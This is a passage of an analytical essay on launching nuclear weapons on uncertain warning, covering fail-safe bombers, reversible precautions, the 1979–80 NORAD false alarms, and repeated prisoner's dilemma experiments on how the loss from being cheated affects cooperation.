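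The Trump administration has since begun to revise nuclear strategy. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told the Senate that there would be no formal nuclear posture review, and he praised the declaratory policy of Trump's first term, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. By August the Pentagon was planning guidance that would put more emphasis on limited nuclear strikes and possibly less on "damage limitation", which includes destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) suggests that this change might avoid a strategic arms race but could also make the United States rely more on threats to use nuclear weapons first. By Schelling's reasoning, reducing the threat to Russian and Chinese forces would make it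 safer for those governments to wait out an alarm, but threats of first use would make waiting more dangerous.

Russia's doctrine also permits a nuclear response to a warning. According to Kommersant (2024), the 2020 and November 2024 versions both allow nuclear use on reliable information that ballistic missiles are heading for Russia or its allies. The 2024 version adds a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons that cross the Russian border. Many such weapons carry conventional explosives, so even an accurate report of their launch might not mean that a nuclear attack had begun.

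China is moving away from riding out an attack before it responds. For half a century it stored its warheads apart from its missiles and planned to retaliate after an attack, so a few minutes' warning made little difference. *Launch on warning* (Gorgoń, 2026) describes the satellites, radars and missile units that now allow China to fire before enemy warheads arrive. In one reported exercise, a brigade launched its missile and dispersed its equipment a minute before the simulated strike was due. The change makes sense if China's silos could not survive an American attack, as the CSIS modelling suggests. But China now depends more on a warning system that is still fragile. It has an estimated three to five warning satellites, and losing one might blind the network.

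Chinese sources disagree about whether launching on warning is compatible with the country's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. A 2013 military text would allow a counterstrike once China was certain that enemy missiles were on their way. In 2019 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, said that launching on warning violates the promise.

### Is an early launch worth the risk?

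M covers the retaliatory power lost on the ground and any later damage that a quick strike on the enemy's remaining weapons could have prevented. It leaves out the damage to cities from missiles already in flight, because those missiles will land whether or not the victim fires back. F is the harm from starting a nuclear war with a country that had not attacked.

Suppose that a convincing false alarm occurs once in 20 years and a real surprise attack once in 1,000. Only about 2% of alarms would be real, and launching would make sense only if M were more than 50 times F. These rates are invented, but American warning systems did produce serious false alarms in 1979 and 1980, while no country has suffered a surprise nuclear attack by missile. It is hard to see how M could be 50 times F for a country with missile submarines at sea. The argument is weaker in a crisis, when a real attack is much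 more likely.

Defenders of prompt launch value it mainly as a deterrent. IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, argues that a visible ability and willingness to use nuclear weapons quickly complicates an adversary's plans and makes a nuclear attack less likely. If so, keeping the option lowers the chance of an attack on ordinary days, even if launching on a given alarm would be a mistake. But keeping it credible requires ready missiles and procedures, which a president could then use by mistake.

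The benefit of launching promptly depends on which forces would survive an attack if the country waited. An article in War on the Rocks cites an analysis in which the United States has more warheads for each remaining target after a Russian first strike than before it, because many American silos would survive and many Russian silos would be empty and no longer worth hitting. The Congressional Research Service notes that bombers already in the air and missiles on submarines could let a president delay, though some analysts believe the command system was designed for prompt launch.

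The command system is the weaker part of the case for riding out an attack. Submarines cannot retaliate without orders, and the Carnegie Endowment (2019) warns that an attack could destroy the communications network or kill the president. It proposes "decide under attack", an option that would let the president order a delayed response. The order would stand even if the president were then killed, and the delay would allow time to discover a false alarm. Dumbacher thinks the armed forces are unlikely to adopt this option because of doubts about how it would affect deterrence and allies' confidence.

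Plans for prompt launch may also encourage a first strike. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, a RAND study, used invented crises and research on errors of judgement to examine how a leader might come to order one. Commanders who believe their missiles must leave before enemy warheads land may doubt they could launch them in a few minutes, and so may decide in a crisis that they have to fire first.

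Davis could not test this against real nuclear crises, but the mechanism is plausible, and it turns a plan for responding to an attack into a reason to launch one. He recommended command systems that could survive an attack. He also wanted planners to keep reminding leaders that even a first strike could not save their country, so that the worst apparent consequence of striking second would no longer be a reason to strike first.

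For the United States, waiting out a warning looks like the better policy as long as its submarines and some means of commanding them would survive an attack. A country that depends on exposed silos has a stronger reason to launch on warning, but it also has a reason to replace the silos with something safer.

### When each side is unsure what the other knows

In Schelling's simplest model, both sides know the exact chance that the other will attack irrationally or by mistake. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008 working paper; journal article 2010) drops this assumption. In its model, two armed groups choose in each round between peace and attack. If both choose peace, they enjoy its benefits and play again. Any attack starts a war. In war, a group does best if it surprises the other, worse if both attack at once, and worst if it is surprised.

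In this model, F is the value of lasting peace minus the payoff from surprising a peaceful neighbour. M is the payoff from attacking at the same time as the neighbour minus the payoff from being surprised. If both groups know exactly what peace is worth to them, peace can last whenever F is at least zero, and M does not matter. Each group can count on the other to hold back, so neither has to prepare for a surprise attack. Under these conditions, more weapons on both sides always make peace easier to sustain, because they make war worse even for the group that starts it.

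Suppose each group sees only its own slightly inaccurate estimate of what peace is worth. A group stays peaceful if its estimate is above some cutoff and attacks if it is below. Consider two equal groups, one with an estimate exactly at the cutoff. The other's estimate is about as likely to be below the cutoff as above it, so the first group faces roughly a 50% chance of attack. It does better by staying peaceful only if its threshold is above 50%, which requires F to be greater than M. More accurate estimates don't remove the problem, because a group at the cutoff still can't tell whether the other group's estimate is above or below it.

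More weapons on both sides now have two effects. They raise F by making war worse for the attacker, and they can raise M if the weapons hurt the victim of a surprise attack more than a group that attacks at the same time as its rival. Peace becomes easier if F rises faster than M, and harder if M rises faster than F. In the invented figures below, lasting peace is worth 100.

| Weapons on both sides | Surprises the other | Both attack at once | Is surprised | F | M | Threshold |
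|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 60 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 30 | 57% |
| Intermediate | 50 | 20 | −50 | 50 | 70 | 42% |
| Extremely destructive | −900 | −980 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 98% |

Peace could last in all three rows with shared certainty, but with slight doubts it fails in the middle row, even though an attacker gains less from surprise there than in the first. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that this could explain why semi-automatic guns seem to have fuelled civil wars in Africa while nuclear weapons seem to have kept the superpowers from fighting directly. They did not test this explanation against data on wars.

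Their result for nuclear weapons depends on the assumption that, once arsenals are very large, the disadvantage of being attacked by surprise rather than attacking at the same time is little greater than at any lower level of arms. The RAND studies give reason to question this. The assumption can fail when bombers are on open airfields, because a first strike would destroy most of them. Two nuclear powers with exposed forces could therefore be in the position shown in the middle row.

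Retaliatory capacity therefore makes it safer to wait out an alarm only if it would survive an attack. If it would, it lowers its owner's M and raises the rival's F. Adding exposed weapons on both sides may have the opposite effect, as with the unprotected missiles in Europe.

Unequal strength can be safer than equal strength. An overwhelmingly strong group has little to fear from a surprise attack, and a very weak one gains almost nothing by striking first, so M can be low for both. Chassang and Padró i Miquel found conditions under which such a pair stays at peace while two equal groups would fight. The weaker group still needs enough weapons to make attacking it unprofitable.

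The promise of outside help can also work by lowering M. With shared certainty, peacekeepers who are expected to arrive late make war more likely, because they shorten the punishment an attacker fears. When the groups are unsure of each other, the same promise may preserve peace by making a surprise attack less damaging to the victim. The promise works best in wars where the victim would otherwise keep falling further behind. If the victim could soon hit back effectively, only early help is useful.

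Protection from attack has a similar double effect. In *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008) model two equal countries, one of which acquires missile defences or bunkers. These reduce its fear of a surprise attack, but they also shield it from retaliation if it is the aggressor. Because surprise matters only in the opening round of a war and retaliation matters in every later round, defences make peace harder to keep between governments that give enough weight to the future, unless the defences help the victim of a surprise attack far more than anyone else. Missile submarines largely avoid this problem because they preserve the ability to retaliate without protecting their owner's cities.

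An alliance that sends help only to the victim of an unprovoked attack reduces the fear of a surprise attack without helping an aggressor. But the allies have to be able to tell who struck first, which may be very difficult if the war began with a false alarm.

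## Recallable bombers and other responses that can be undone

A government can respond to a warning with steps short of war that it can still undo. In 1958 the US Air Force adopted such a step for its bombers, a procedure it first called "fail-safe".

### Why silence meant return

After a serious but uncertain warning, the bombers would take off, fly set routes to a turning point and head back unless they had received an explicit order to continue. According to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, an underground command post near Omaha would send the takeoff order to some or all of about 70 bases, and the turning point varied with every mission.

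Wohlstetter explained the fail-safe rule by comparing it with sending the bombers towards their targets and recalling them if the alarm proved false. Under the recall rule, a crew that hears nothing flies on, so a single broken radio could turn a false alarm into a war. Under fail-safe, the crew goes home instead, and a broken radio during a real attack would reduce the retaliation by one bomber.

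Suppose 500 bombers take off and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of missing a message. Under a recall rule, one false alarm has a 39% chance of sending at least one bomber on to its target, and over ten false alarms the chance exceeds 99%. Under fail-safe, with the same radios, an average of half a bomber would miss the order to proceed and turn back in a real attack.

Fail-safe works less well if an enemy destroys the headquarters or jams every channel, because the whole force then turns back. It therefore depends heavily on the third of Wohlstetter's six conditions, that leaders can decide to retaliate and get the order through. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, which Wohlstetter wrote with his colleague Henry Rowen in 1959, described positive signals as essential for avoiding accidental war, and in the same passage called for command centres and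 communications that would survive an attack.

The Soviet Union later dealt with this weakness in nearly the opposite way, by counting silence towards launching. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the Soviet Perimeter system could launch a semi-automatic nuclear strike under conditions such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the country's leaders.

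The proposal for fail-safe goes back at least to the 1956 RAND study on protecting the bombers. In the introduction to the collection by Zarate and Sokolski, Zarate lists it among the measures that Wohlstetter, Hoffman and Rowen recommended there, and says Strategic Air Command (SAC) adopted it in spring 1958. Zarate writes as an admirer, but his dates put the RAND proposal well before the Air Force's decision. They don't rule out that Air Force officers had the same idea independently. By the time the National Security Council returned to the subject in 1958, officials had renamed the procedure "positive control", which Wohlstetter thought less descriptive.

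The U.S. Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, from March 1958, made the military case for launching bombers under fail-safe. Future radars would pick up false targets, and the chief of staff would not want to fire missiles on such evidence because nobody could turn them back. Launching the bombers, he wrote, would put part of the force in the air "without the slightest risk" if the alarm was false. Wohlstetter was more cautious. He thought the procedure reduced the chance of a mistaken war but did not remove it, and he pointed to recent accidents with B-47 bombers in Morocco and South Carolina.

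### A second threshold

Call a protective step that an agent can withdraw at small cost a hold. Keep F, the cost of a false alarm, at 10, and M, the cost of a missed threat, at 90. An agent that can only act or wait should then act when the probability of hostility, p, exceeds 10%. Now add a hold that costs 1 if the stranger is harmless and leaves an extra loss of 10 if the stranger is hostile. That 10 covers whatever the agent still loses after the hold has protected it and given it time to find out more. The expected extra losses are:

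- waiting: 90p
- holding: (1 − p) + 10p
- acting irreversibly: 10(1 − p)

Holding has the lowest expected loss when p is between 1/81 (about 1.2%) and 9/19 (about 47%). Waiting is best below that range, and acting irreversibly is best above it. Adding the option to hold therefore makes an agent slower to attack and quicker to take mild precautions. With only the other two options, an agent would have attacked if it put the chance of hostility at 30% and done nothing if it put it at 5%, but now it holds in both cases.

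These gains shrink as the hold becomes more expensive or protects less.

| Cost of the hold if the other is harmless | Loss that remains if the other is hostile | Hold above | Act irreversibly above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.2% | 47% |
| 5 | 10 | 5.9% | 33% |
| 1 | 45 | 2.2% | 17% |
| 5 | 45 | 10% | 10% |

In the last row the two thresholds meet, so there is no probability at which holding is the best choice. The hold costs half as much as a false alarm and prevents half the loss from a missed threat, which sounds like a reasonable compromise but is worth nothing. Writing c for the cost of the hold and L for the loss that remains, a hold is useful only if

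c/F + L/M < 1.

A hold can therefore let a fair amount of harm through if it has few drawbacks, but it has to protect very well if it has serious ones. Taking off under fail-safe had few drawbacks and protected well, as long as the bombers had time to get away. A government deciding whether to launch missiles on warning had no equivalent option, because it could not recall a missile in flight.

### Three false alarms

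In three of the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, commanders took precautions that they then had to undo.

| Date | What the screens showed | Steps taken | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines | Ten fighters and the president's flying command post took off | Six to eight minutes until officers judged the warning false |
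| 3 June 1980 | Two missiles from submarines, then 200, and later land-based missiles | Bomber crews started their engines; the Pacific Command's flying command post took off | 33 minutes until SAC ended its alert |
| 6 June 1980 | About 2,000 land-based missiles | Bomber crews started their engines | 17 minutes until SAC ended its alert |

The November alarm began when a simulated attack meant for testing got into the live system at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles. The false attack also appeared at SAC and the Pentagon. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded an explanation that the defense secretary, Harold Brown, had written for President Carter. Within about a minute, officers noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Brown wrote that it took under six minutes to reach a firm conclusion, while the Air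 Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight.

Accounts differ about the bombers. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, bomber crews went to their planes that day, and according to Kimball (2019), American bomber and missile forces were on full alert. Brown told Carter in a memorandum that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown's version is probably more reliable. He had an interest in reassuring the president, but in the same memorandum he treated the launch of the fighters and the command post as a problem to correct, and when bomber crews started their engines the following June, he reported it openly.

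A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarm on 3 June. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), SAC ordered its crews to start their engines less than two minutes after the first false display. SAC knew the data was ambiguous but gave the order to make sure the bombers could get away.

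Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated the June alarms for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. The bomber crews soon shut down their engines but stayed in their aircraft as more phantom missiles appeared. Officers at every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were receiving different numbers.

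The precautions continued after officers had recognized the alarm as false. The duty officer at the Pentagon called a "threat assessment conference", a telephone discussion among senior commanders, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But calling such a conference also started takeoff preparations for the Pacific Command's flying command post. According to Hart and Goldwater, the plane took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that no attack was coming.

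Three days later NORAD reproduced the fault while trying to find it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum written that day, records that the president's command post did not move this time. NORAD then switched to a backup computer.

No bomber taxied or took off in June, so the fail-safe rule went untested. The crews had taken an even milder step, using some fuel and losing a night's sleep. The secretary told Carter that "nothing irreversible was done" (Brown 1980, in *False Missile Alerts*). This fits the model, in which a hold is the right response to an alarm that is probably false but would be disastrous to ignore if real. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if an alarm looked real for longer.

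One episode suggests how quickly the estimate of p could rise for someone away from the warning screens. Robert Gates, a former White House aide and later defense secretary, recounted that a call woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning with news of about 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate and was a minute away from telephoning Carter when a third call reported that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive places this in November 1979, but Kimball's date of 3 June 1980 is more likely, because the November alarm came in mid-morning, Washington time, and the figure of 2,200 looks like an error caused by the faulty chip.

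If Gates's account is right, the hold at the bomber bases did little to ease the pressure on Brzezinski. He believed the president would have only three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Starting the bombers' engines protected them, but it gave nobody more time to decide whether to launch the missiles in their silos.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had never been close to nuclear war in June, because people had checked the machines' reports at every step. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured. He argued that officials might have launched the bombers or done something more dangerous if Soviet missile tests had happened at the same moment or if relations had been much worse. All three alarms came outside an acute crisis, and working sensors contradicted them almost at once, so they were a much easier test than an alarm without those advantages would be.

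Finding the causes did not resolve the problem either. Hartinger (1980), who commanded NORAD, reported that months of testing had failed to reproduce the exact fault of November. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), GAO, Congress's auditing agency, judged the November and June failures preventable but expected other false signs of launches to recur because no system could cover every exception.

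### What the other side sees

Launching recallable bombers is a mild response only if the other side can tell it from an attack. Soviet officials protested in 1958 after an inaccurate press report suggested that SAC sent large numbers of bombers towards Russia whenever radar showed something odd. American officials replied that such flights had taken place only in planned exercises, and that if the Russians feared surprise attack they should accept President Eisenhower's "open skies" proposal for aerial inspection. Wohlstetter found this last point absurd, because a photograph taken from 40,000 feet would not show what the men in a missile base intended or whether bombers on a fail-safe flight were going to turn round.

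Soviet planners had reason to be nervous about American bombers in the air. The National Security Archive reports that by the mid-1950s American nuclear commanders assumed that warning of a Soviet attack would require a quick pre-emptive strike on Soviet nuclear forces. A bomber take-off could be either a precaution or the start of that strike.

After the November 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the mistake was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Press reports that top American leaders had not been told of it at the time particularly worried him. The White House replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, thought the reply gratuitously insulting, and what he saw as complacency about false alerts disturbed him. In 1980 journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert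 on their own warning systems and respond with an alert of their own, starting a chain reaction. A defence official could say only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

The cost of a hold should include the chance that it will be misread. Suppose one hold in ten provokes the same war that a mistaken attack would have started. With F at 10, this raises the hold's cost from 1 to 2. The threshold for irreversible action then falls from 47% to 44%, and the threshold for holding doubles to 2.4%. Holding is still far better than attacking on doubtful evidence, because a mistaken attack would certainly start the war. But a government that faces many weak alarms should hold less readily, or choose a step that is harder to misread, such as having crews start their engines on the ground instead of sending the bombers north.

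Telling the other side about an accident also helps. Schelling suggested that a government could inform its rival that it knew what had happened was an accident, and ask it to take no action until the situation was clear. The rival would then not have to guess what had happened or how the government was interpreting it. In 1960 the US secretary of state, Christian Herter, proposed that during a major crisis observers might help verify that neither side was preparing a surprise attack. Schelling thought this could be useful, but that observers might also help an enemy aim at a country's weapons or learn when those weapons were briefly out of action.

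### Standing down together

An alert is easy to call off when only one side has gone on alert. In June 1980 SAC could send its crews back to barracks without considering how the Soviet Union would react, because the Soviet Union was not known to have gone on alert. Schelling considered the harder case, in which an incident sends both sides to extraordinary alert. Each side is then fairly well protected against attack but also well placed to attack if the other relaxes too early, so both may want to stand down but be unwilling to go first.

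Bombers that have flown out and back need fuel and rested crews before they can fly again, so a force that returns all at once may be easier to destroy than if it had never left. Standing down therefore raises M again for a few hours. The hold still does little harm if the alarm was false and the rival is calm, but it may do much more if the rival has been frightened too.

Staying on alert is also risky because, as Schelling noted, accidents and false alarms may be more frequent on extraordinary alert, and each side is more likely to take them seriously. He proposed "synchronized relaxation", in which the two governments agree on a schedule for standing down in step. They would need a way to negotiate quickly, and each would need to work out beforehand what sequence would reassure both itself and its enemy. He also thought that governments in this position might accept inspection they would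 ordinarily refuse, if the other side accepted it too. A small standing group of inspectors, ready to go where a host invited them, would not be very expensive.

The proposal depends on both governments wanting to step back and being able to talk. Even then, Schelling thought they might be unable to return to their old arrangements after a temporary high alert if each believed that the other had held back only because the alert made a surprise attack impossible. He thought rapid disarmament might then suddenly look attractive, because war would otherwise seem nearly inevitable.

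### Small attacks and frequent alarms

An adversary who expects only a mild response may try small attacks to test the defender. How much this matters depends on whether the attacker still gains when the defender responds with a hold. In the limiting case used earlier, the adversary knows how much the defender loses in each outcome and adjusts to it, and the defender loses 10 by striking whether or not the threat is real. If the defender has only two options, the adversary attacks in 10% of encounters and the defender loses 10 on average. Suppose the defender also has the hold from the first row of the table. If the attacker still gains against a hold, the attack rate can climb to 47%, and the defender still loses 10 on average. If the attacker gains nothing against a hold, the rate falls to 1.2% and the defender's average loss to about 1.2.

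A bomber force already in the air is close to the favourable case, since an attacker who hits empty runways has wasted much of the attack, while a protest note after a raid is close to the unfavourable one. A defender can also limit how long it will tolerate repeated probes, because each one is evidence about the other side and may raise the defender's estimate of p above the upper threshold.

Wohlstetter also worried that graduated responses could lead too smoothly, through a series of small steps, from a limited war between nuclear powers to a general one. He wanted planners to look for clear breaks between one level of violence and the next. Fail-safe contains such a break, because a crew needs a separate order to go beyond the turning point. A series of responses in which each step automatically triggers the next would have no such break. One step triggered another in this way, on a small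 scale, in June 1980, when the Pacific Command's plane took off because somebody had convened a conference.

The losses from frequent holds also add up. In the worked example, a hold saves 80 when the stranger is hostile and wastes 1 when the stranger is harmless, so 80 needless holds cancel out the saving from one useful hold. Brown explained to Carter that SAC had to hold so often because it had changed how it protected its bombers. In the 1950s and 1960s it had kept some armed bombers in the air at all times. By 1980 it kept them on the ground and trusted its warning system to give them time to escape, so it had to raise their readiness at any sign of missiles, however unlikely.

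Most alarms ended well before that stage. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences among the command posts between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 to evaluate detections that might have been threats to North America. Only four incidents reached a threat assessment conference. Two began with real objects, a falling rocket body and a Soviet training launch. The next level, a missile attack conference, would have brought in the president, and nobody had ever called one.

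Part of the harm of a needless hold is its effect on the next alarm. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause anyone to ignore a real one. The controllers had recognized the bad data quickly but then seemed confused while they searched for its source. Senators Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack during that search.

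Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of a missile attack. After the false alarm on 3 June, SAC required him, under most conditions, to first compare NORAD's message with the sensors' direct reports. The comparison takes time that the bombers might need in a real attack, but on 3 June it would have shown that the sensors had detected nothing.

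## Games that vary the loss from being cheated, played by people and by language models

In a laboratory, researchers can vary how much people lose by missing a threat and count how many still risk cooperating. They can't rerun June 1980 with sturdier bombers to see whether Strategic Air Command would have waited longer before its crews started their engines. The game they have studied most in the laboratory is the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

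In each round, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S, which economists call the sucker's payoff. T is the largest payoff, followed by R, P and S. Each player therefore gets more in that round by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

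To compare games with different payoffs, researchers rescale them so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation is worth 1. Two numbers then describe the whole game:

g = (T − R)/(R − P)

ℓ = (P − S)/(R − P)

Here g is the gain from cheating a cooperator, and ℓ is the loss from being cheated, compared with having defected too. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for example, g is 1 and ℓ is 0.5.

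The players do not know how long the game will last. After each round, a computer continues the game with a fixed probability δ. If δ is 75%, the game lasts four rounds on average.

### Why equilibrium theory ignores the loss

Suppose a player knows that the other follows the "grim" strategy, which means cooperating until the first defection and defecting ever after. Cooperating with a grim player earns 1 per round for an average of 1/(1 − δ) rounds. Cheating earns 1 + g once and nothing afterwards. Two grim players can therefore keep cooperating in equilibrium if

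δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

The formula does not contain ℓ. In this equilibrium nobody cheats, so it should make no difference how much cheating would hurt the victim.

A player who is unsure of the other has to think about ℓ. Let q be the probability that the other is a conditional cooperator of the grim kind, and suppose that otherwise the other always defects. The expected payoffs are:

- playing grim: q/(1 − δ) − (1 − q)ℓ
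- always defecting: q(1 + g)

A grim player who meets a defector loses ℓ only once, in the first round, and then defects too. Cooperating is the better choice when

q > ℓ / (1/(1 − δ) − 1 − g + ℓ).

With a 75% chance of another round and g = 1, the right-hand side is ℓ/(2 + ℓ). If ℓ is 8, a player should cooperate only when at least 80% sure that the other player is a conditional cooperator. If ℓ is 1, being 33% sure is enough. Cutting the loss from 8 to 1 raises the doubt a player can tolerate from 20% to 67%.

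This is again the threshold F/(F + M), where M is ℓ and F is what a player gives up by defecting against a conditional cooperator, which is 1/(1 − δ) − 1 − g, or 2 in the example. The equilibrium condition requires only that F is not negative.

Game theorists call cooperation "risk dominant" if it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other equally likely to be grim or to defect always. The threshold must then be at least 50%, so F must be at least as large as M. Chassang and Padró i Miquel arrived at nearly the same condition for two armed groups that are slightly unsure of each other. In the repeated game it becomes

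δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ).

When the gain from cheating, g, is 1, cooperation can be an equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least 50%, whatever the loss from being cheated, ℓ. For cooperation to be risk dominant, that chance must be at least 67% if ℓ is 1 and 90% if ℓ is 8.

### People cooperate more when being cheated costs less

*Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, 2011) derived a stricter requirement for δ from a set of axioms and tested it on people. When this requirement and the standard one predicted different effects from a change in the game, cooperation changed as the stricter one predicted. An earlier version of the work had already shown that changing the sucker's payoff alone changes how much people cooperate.

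The broadest evidence comes from *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey that pooled the raw data from 15 papers, with 32 combinations of δ, g and ℓ, 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. Each subject played several repeated games, usually with a new partner each time, and so had a chance to learn. Dal Bó, Fréchette or both co-wrote 40% of the papers, and those papers supplied 73% of the subjects, but the main results also hold in other researchers' data.

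Four of the combinations have a 75% chance of another round and a g of 1, and differ only in ℓ. The table shows the share of subjects who cooperated in the first round of their seventh game.

| Loss from being cheated (ℓ) | Suspicion a player can tolerate | Subjects | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 89% | 56 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 114 | 54% |
| 1 | 67% | 42 | 40% |
| 8 | 20% | 20 | 0% |

The rows are in the order the belief formula predicts, whereas equilibrium theory predicts no difference between them. The bottom row comes from a single session of 20 people, and the rows come from different laboratories, so the exact gaps between them are weak evidence.

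In a game with g = 0.5 and ℓ = 3.5, again with a 75% chance of another round, only 5% cooperated, even though the gain from cheating was half that in the table's games. The loss from being cheated was much larger than in the top three rows. A larger loss did not always go with less cooperation. With g at 0.83, 40% of subjects cooperated when ℓ was 0.5 and 57% when it was 1.17. The 40% comes from one session of 20 people, so the difference may be due to chance or to a difference between laboratories.

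Dal Bó and Fréchette also estimated the effect of ℓ across all 32 combinations, holding g and δ constant. Raising ℓ by 1 lowered first-round cooperation by about 6 percentage points in the subjects' first game, 8 points in the seventh and 14 points in the fifteenth. The last figure is less certain, because only 1,030 people played that many games. By then ℓ mattered nearly as much as g, whose effect was about 16 points.

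Experience makes people more sensitive to this loss, even though equilibrium theory ignores it. One likely reason is that people learn from their partners. A subject whose previous partner had opened with cooperation was 12 percentage points more likely to open with it in the next game. If a high ℓ frightens some people into defecting, their partners meet more defectors and become more suspicious too. In terms of the threshold formula, lowering M raises the level of suspicion at which people will still cooperate, and as more people cooperate, their partners become less suspicious.

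The gains are uneven, however. Where cooperation was possible in equilibrium but not risk dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as in a one-round game. Where it was risk dominant, 56% cooperated in the seventh game and 63% in the fifteenth, compared with 16% and 20% where it was not. Among the risk-dominant games, each 10-point fall in the belief needed to cooperate went with about 11 points more cooperation by the fifteenth game. In the other games the effect was smaller and might have been zero. An agent that would lose a lot from being cheated may therefore have to reduce that loss substantially before its behaviour changes much. Raising its threshold from 10% to 30% would probably do little if most agents around it have similarly low thresholds.

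The belief formula assumes that the other player either cooperates conditionally or always defects, which is a fair simplification of what people do. In most of the games for which researchers have estimated strategies, always defecting, grim, and tit for tat (which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move) together accounted for the majority of play. Few people cooperated unconditionally.

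Raising R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, also lowers ℓ, even if the sucker's payoff stays the same. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 New York University undergraduates play between 23 and 77 repeated games each. T was always 50 points, P was 25 and S was 12, so a cheated player always lost 13 points compared with mutual defection. R was 32, 40 or 48. Since ℓ is the 13-point loss divided by the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection (R − P), it fell from 1.86 to 0.87 to 0.57 as R rose. In the survey's figures for the seventh game, with a 75% chance of another round, cooperation rose from 20% to 53% to 68%. Raising R also cut g, from 2.57 to 0.09, so the experiment can't separate the effect of ℓ from that of g. Favourable conditions also didn't guarantee cooperation, which declined as people gained experience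 in several sessions where it was risk dominant.

Simple learning programs appear to face a similar risk. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) simulated pairs of Q-learners with a one-round memory. These programs learn by trial and error which action earns most. The paper's measure for predicting when they come to cooperate depends on δ and all four payoffs, with the sucker's payoff as the main source of risk in cooperating. The measure also helped predict people's choices in Dal Bó and Fréchette's pooled data.

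### Small losses also make punishment mild

A lower ℓ also has a drawback, which appears when players make mistakes. If two players both follow tit for tat and one defects by accident, they take turns punishing each other until another accident stops them. Forgiving some defections can end this cycle, but a player who forgives too readily encourages cheating.

How much forgiveness is safe? Suppose a player always cooperates after the other has cooperated, and forgives a defection with probability f. Someone who cheats this player once and then goes back to cooperating gains T − R in the first of these rounds. In the next round the player retaliates with probability 1 − f, and the cheater gets S instead of R. If the next round counts as much as the present one and accidents are rare, cheating does not pay as long as

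T − R ≤ (1 − f)(R − S),

which rearranges to

f ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the player can safely forgive up to 33% of defections. If some scheme protects everyone who gets cheated by raising S, the payoff for being cheated, to 0.9, that limit falls to about 5%. Retaliation works by giving the cheater S for a round, so raising S protects the cheater as well as the victim. The player then has to answer almost every accidental defection with another defection, although each one now does little harm.

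Forgiveness has a second limit because a cheater may never return to cooperation. Defecting forever earns T whenever the player forgives and P otherwise, so it earns no more than cooperating if f is at most (R − P)/(T − P). This limit is 50% in the example and does not depend on S. The two limits are equal when ℓ = g. While ℓ is larger than g, the second limit is the lower one, so reducing ℓ does not change how much the player can forgive. Once ℓ is below g, every further cut requires the player to punish more strictly.

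Both limits are tighter in the games in the table, where g is 1 and there is a 75% chance of another round, because the game may end before the punishment arrives. A player can forgive at most 33% of defections whether ℓ is 8 or 1, so cutting ℓ from 8 to 1 raises tolerable suspicion from 20% to 67% without lowering the limit on forgiveness. At ℓ = 0.5 the limit is 11%. At ℓ = 0.25 even strict tit for tat fails to deter a single act of cheating, and only a longer punishment, such as the grim strategy, can deter it.

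People nevertheless cooperated most in the game with ℓ = 0.25, which supports the benefit of a low ℓ. The human data do not test the argument about its drawback, because the computer carried out every choice correctly and showed it to both players, so nobody had to forgive a technical error. First-round choices also cannot show how well a pair recovers after something goes wrong.

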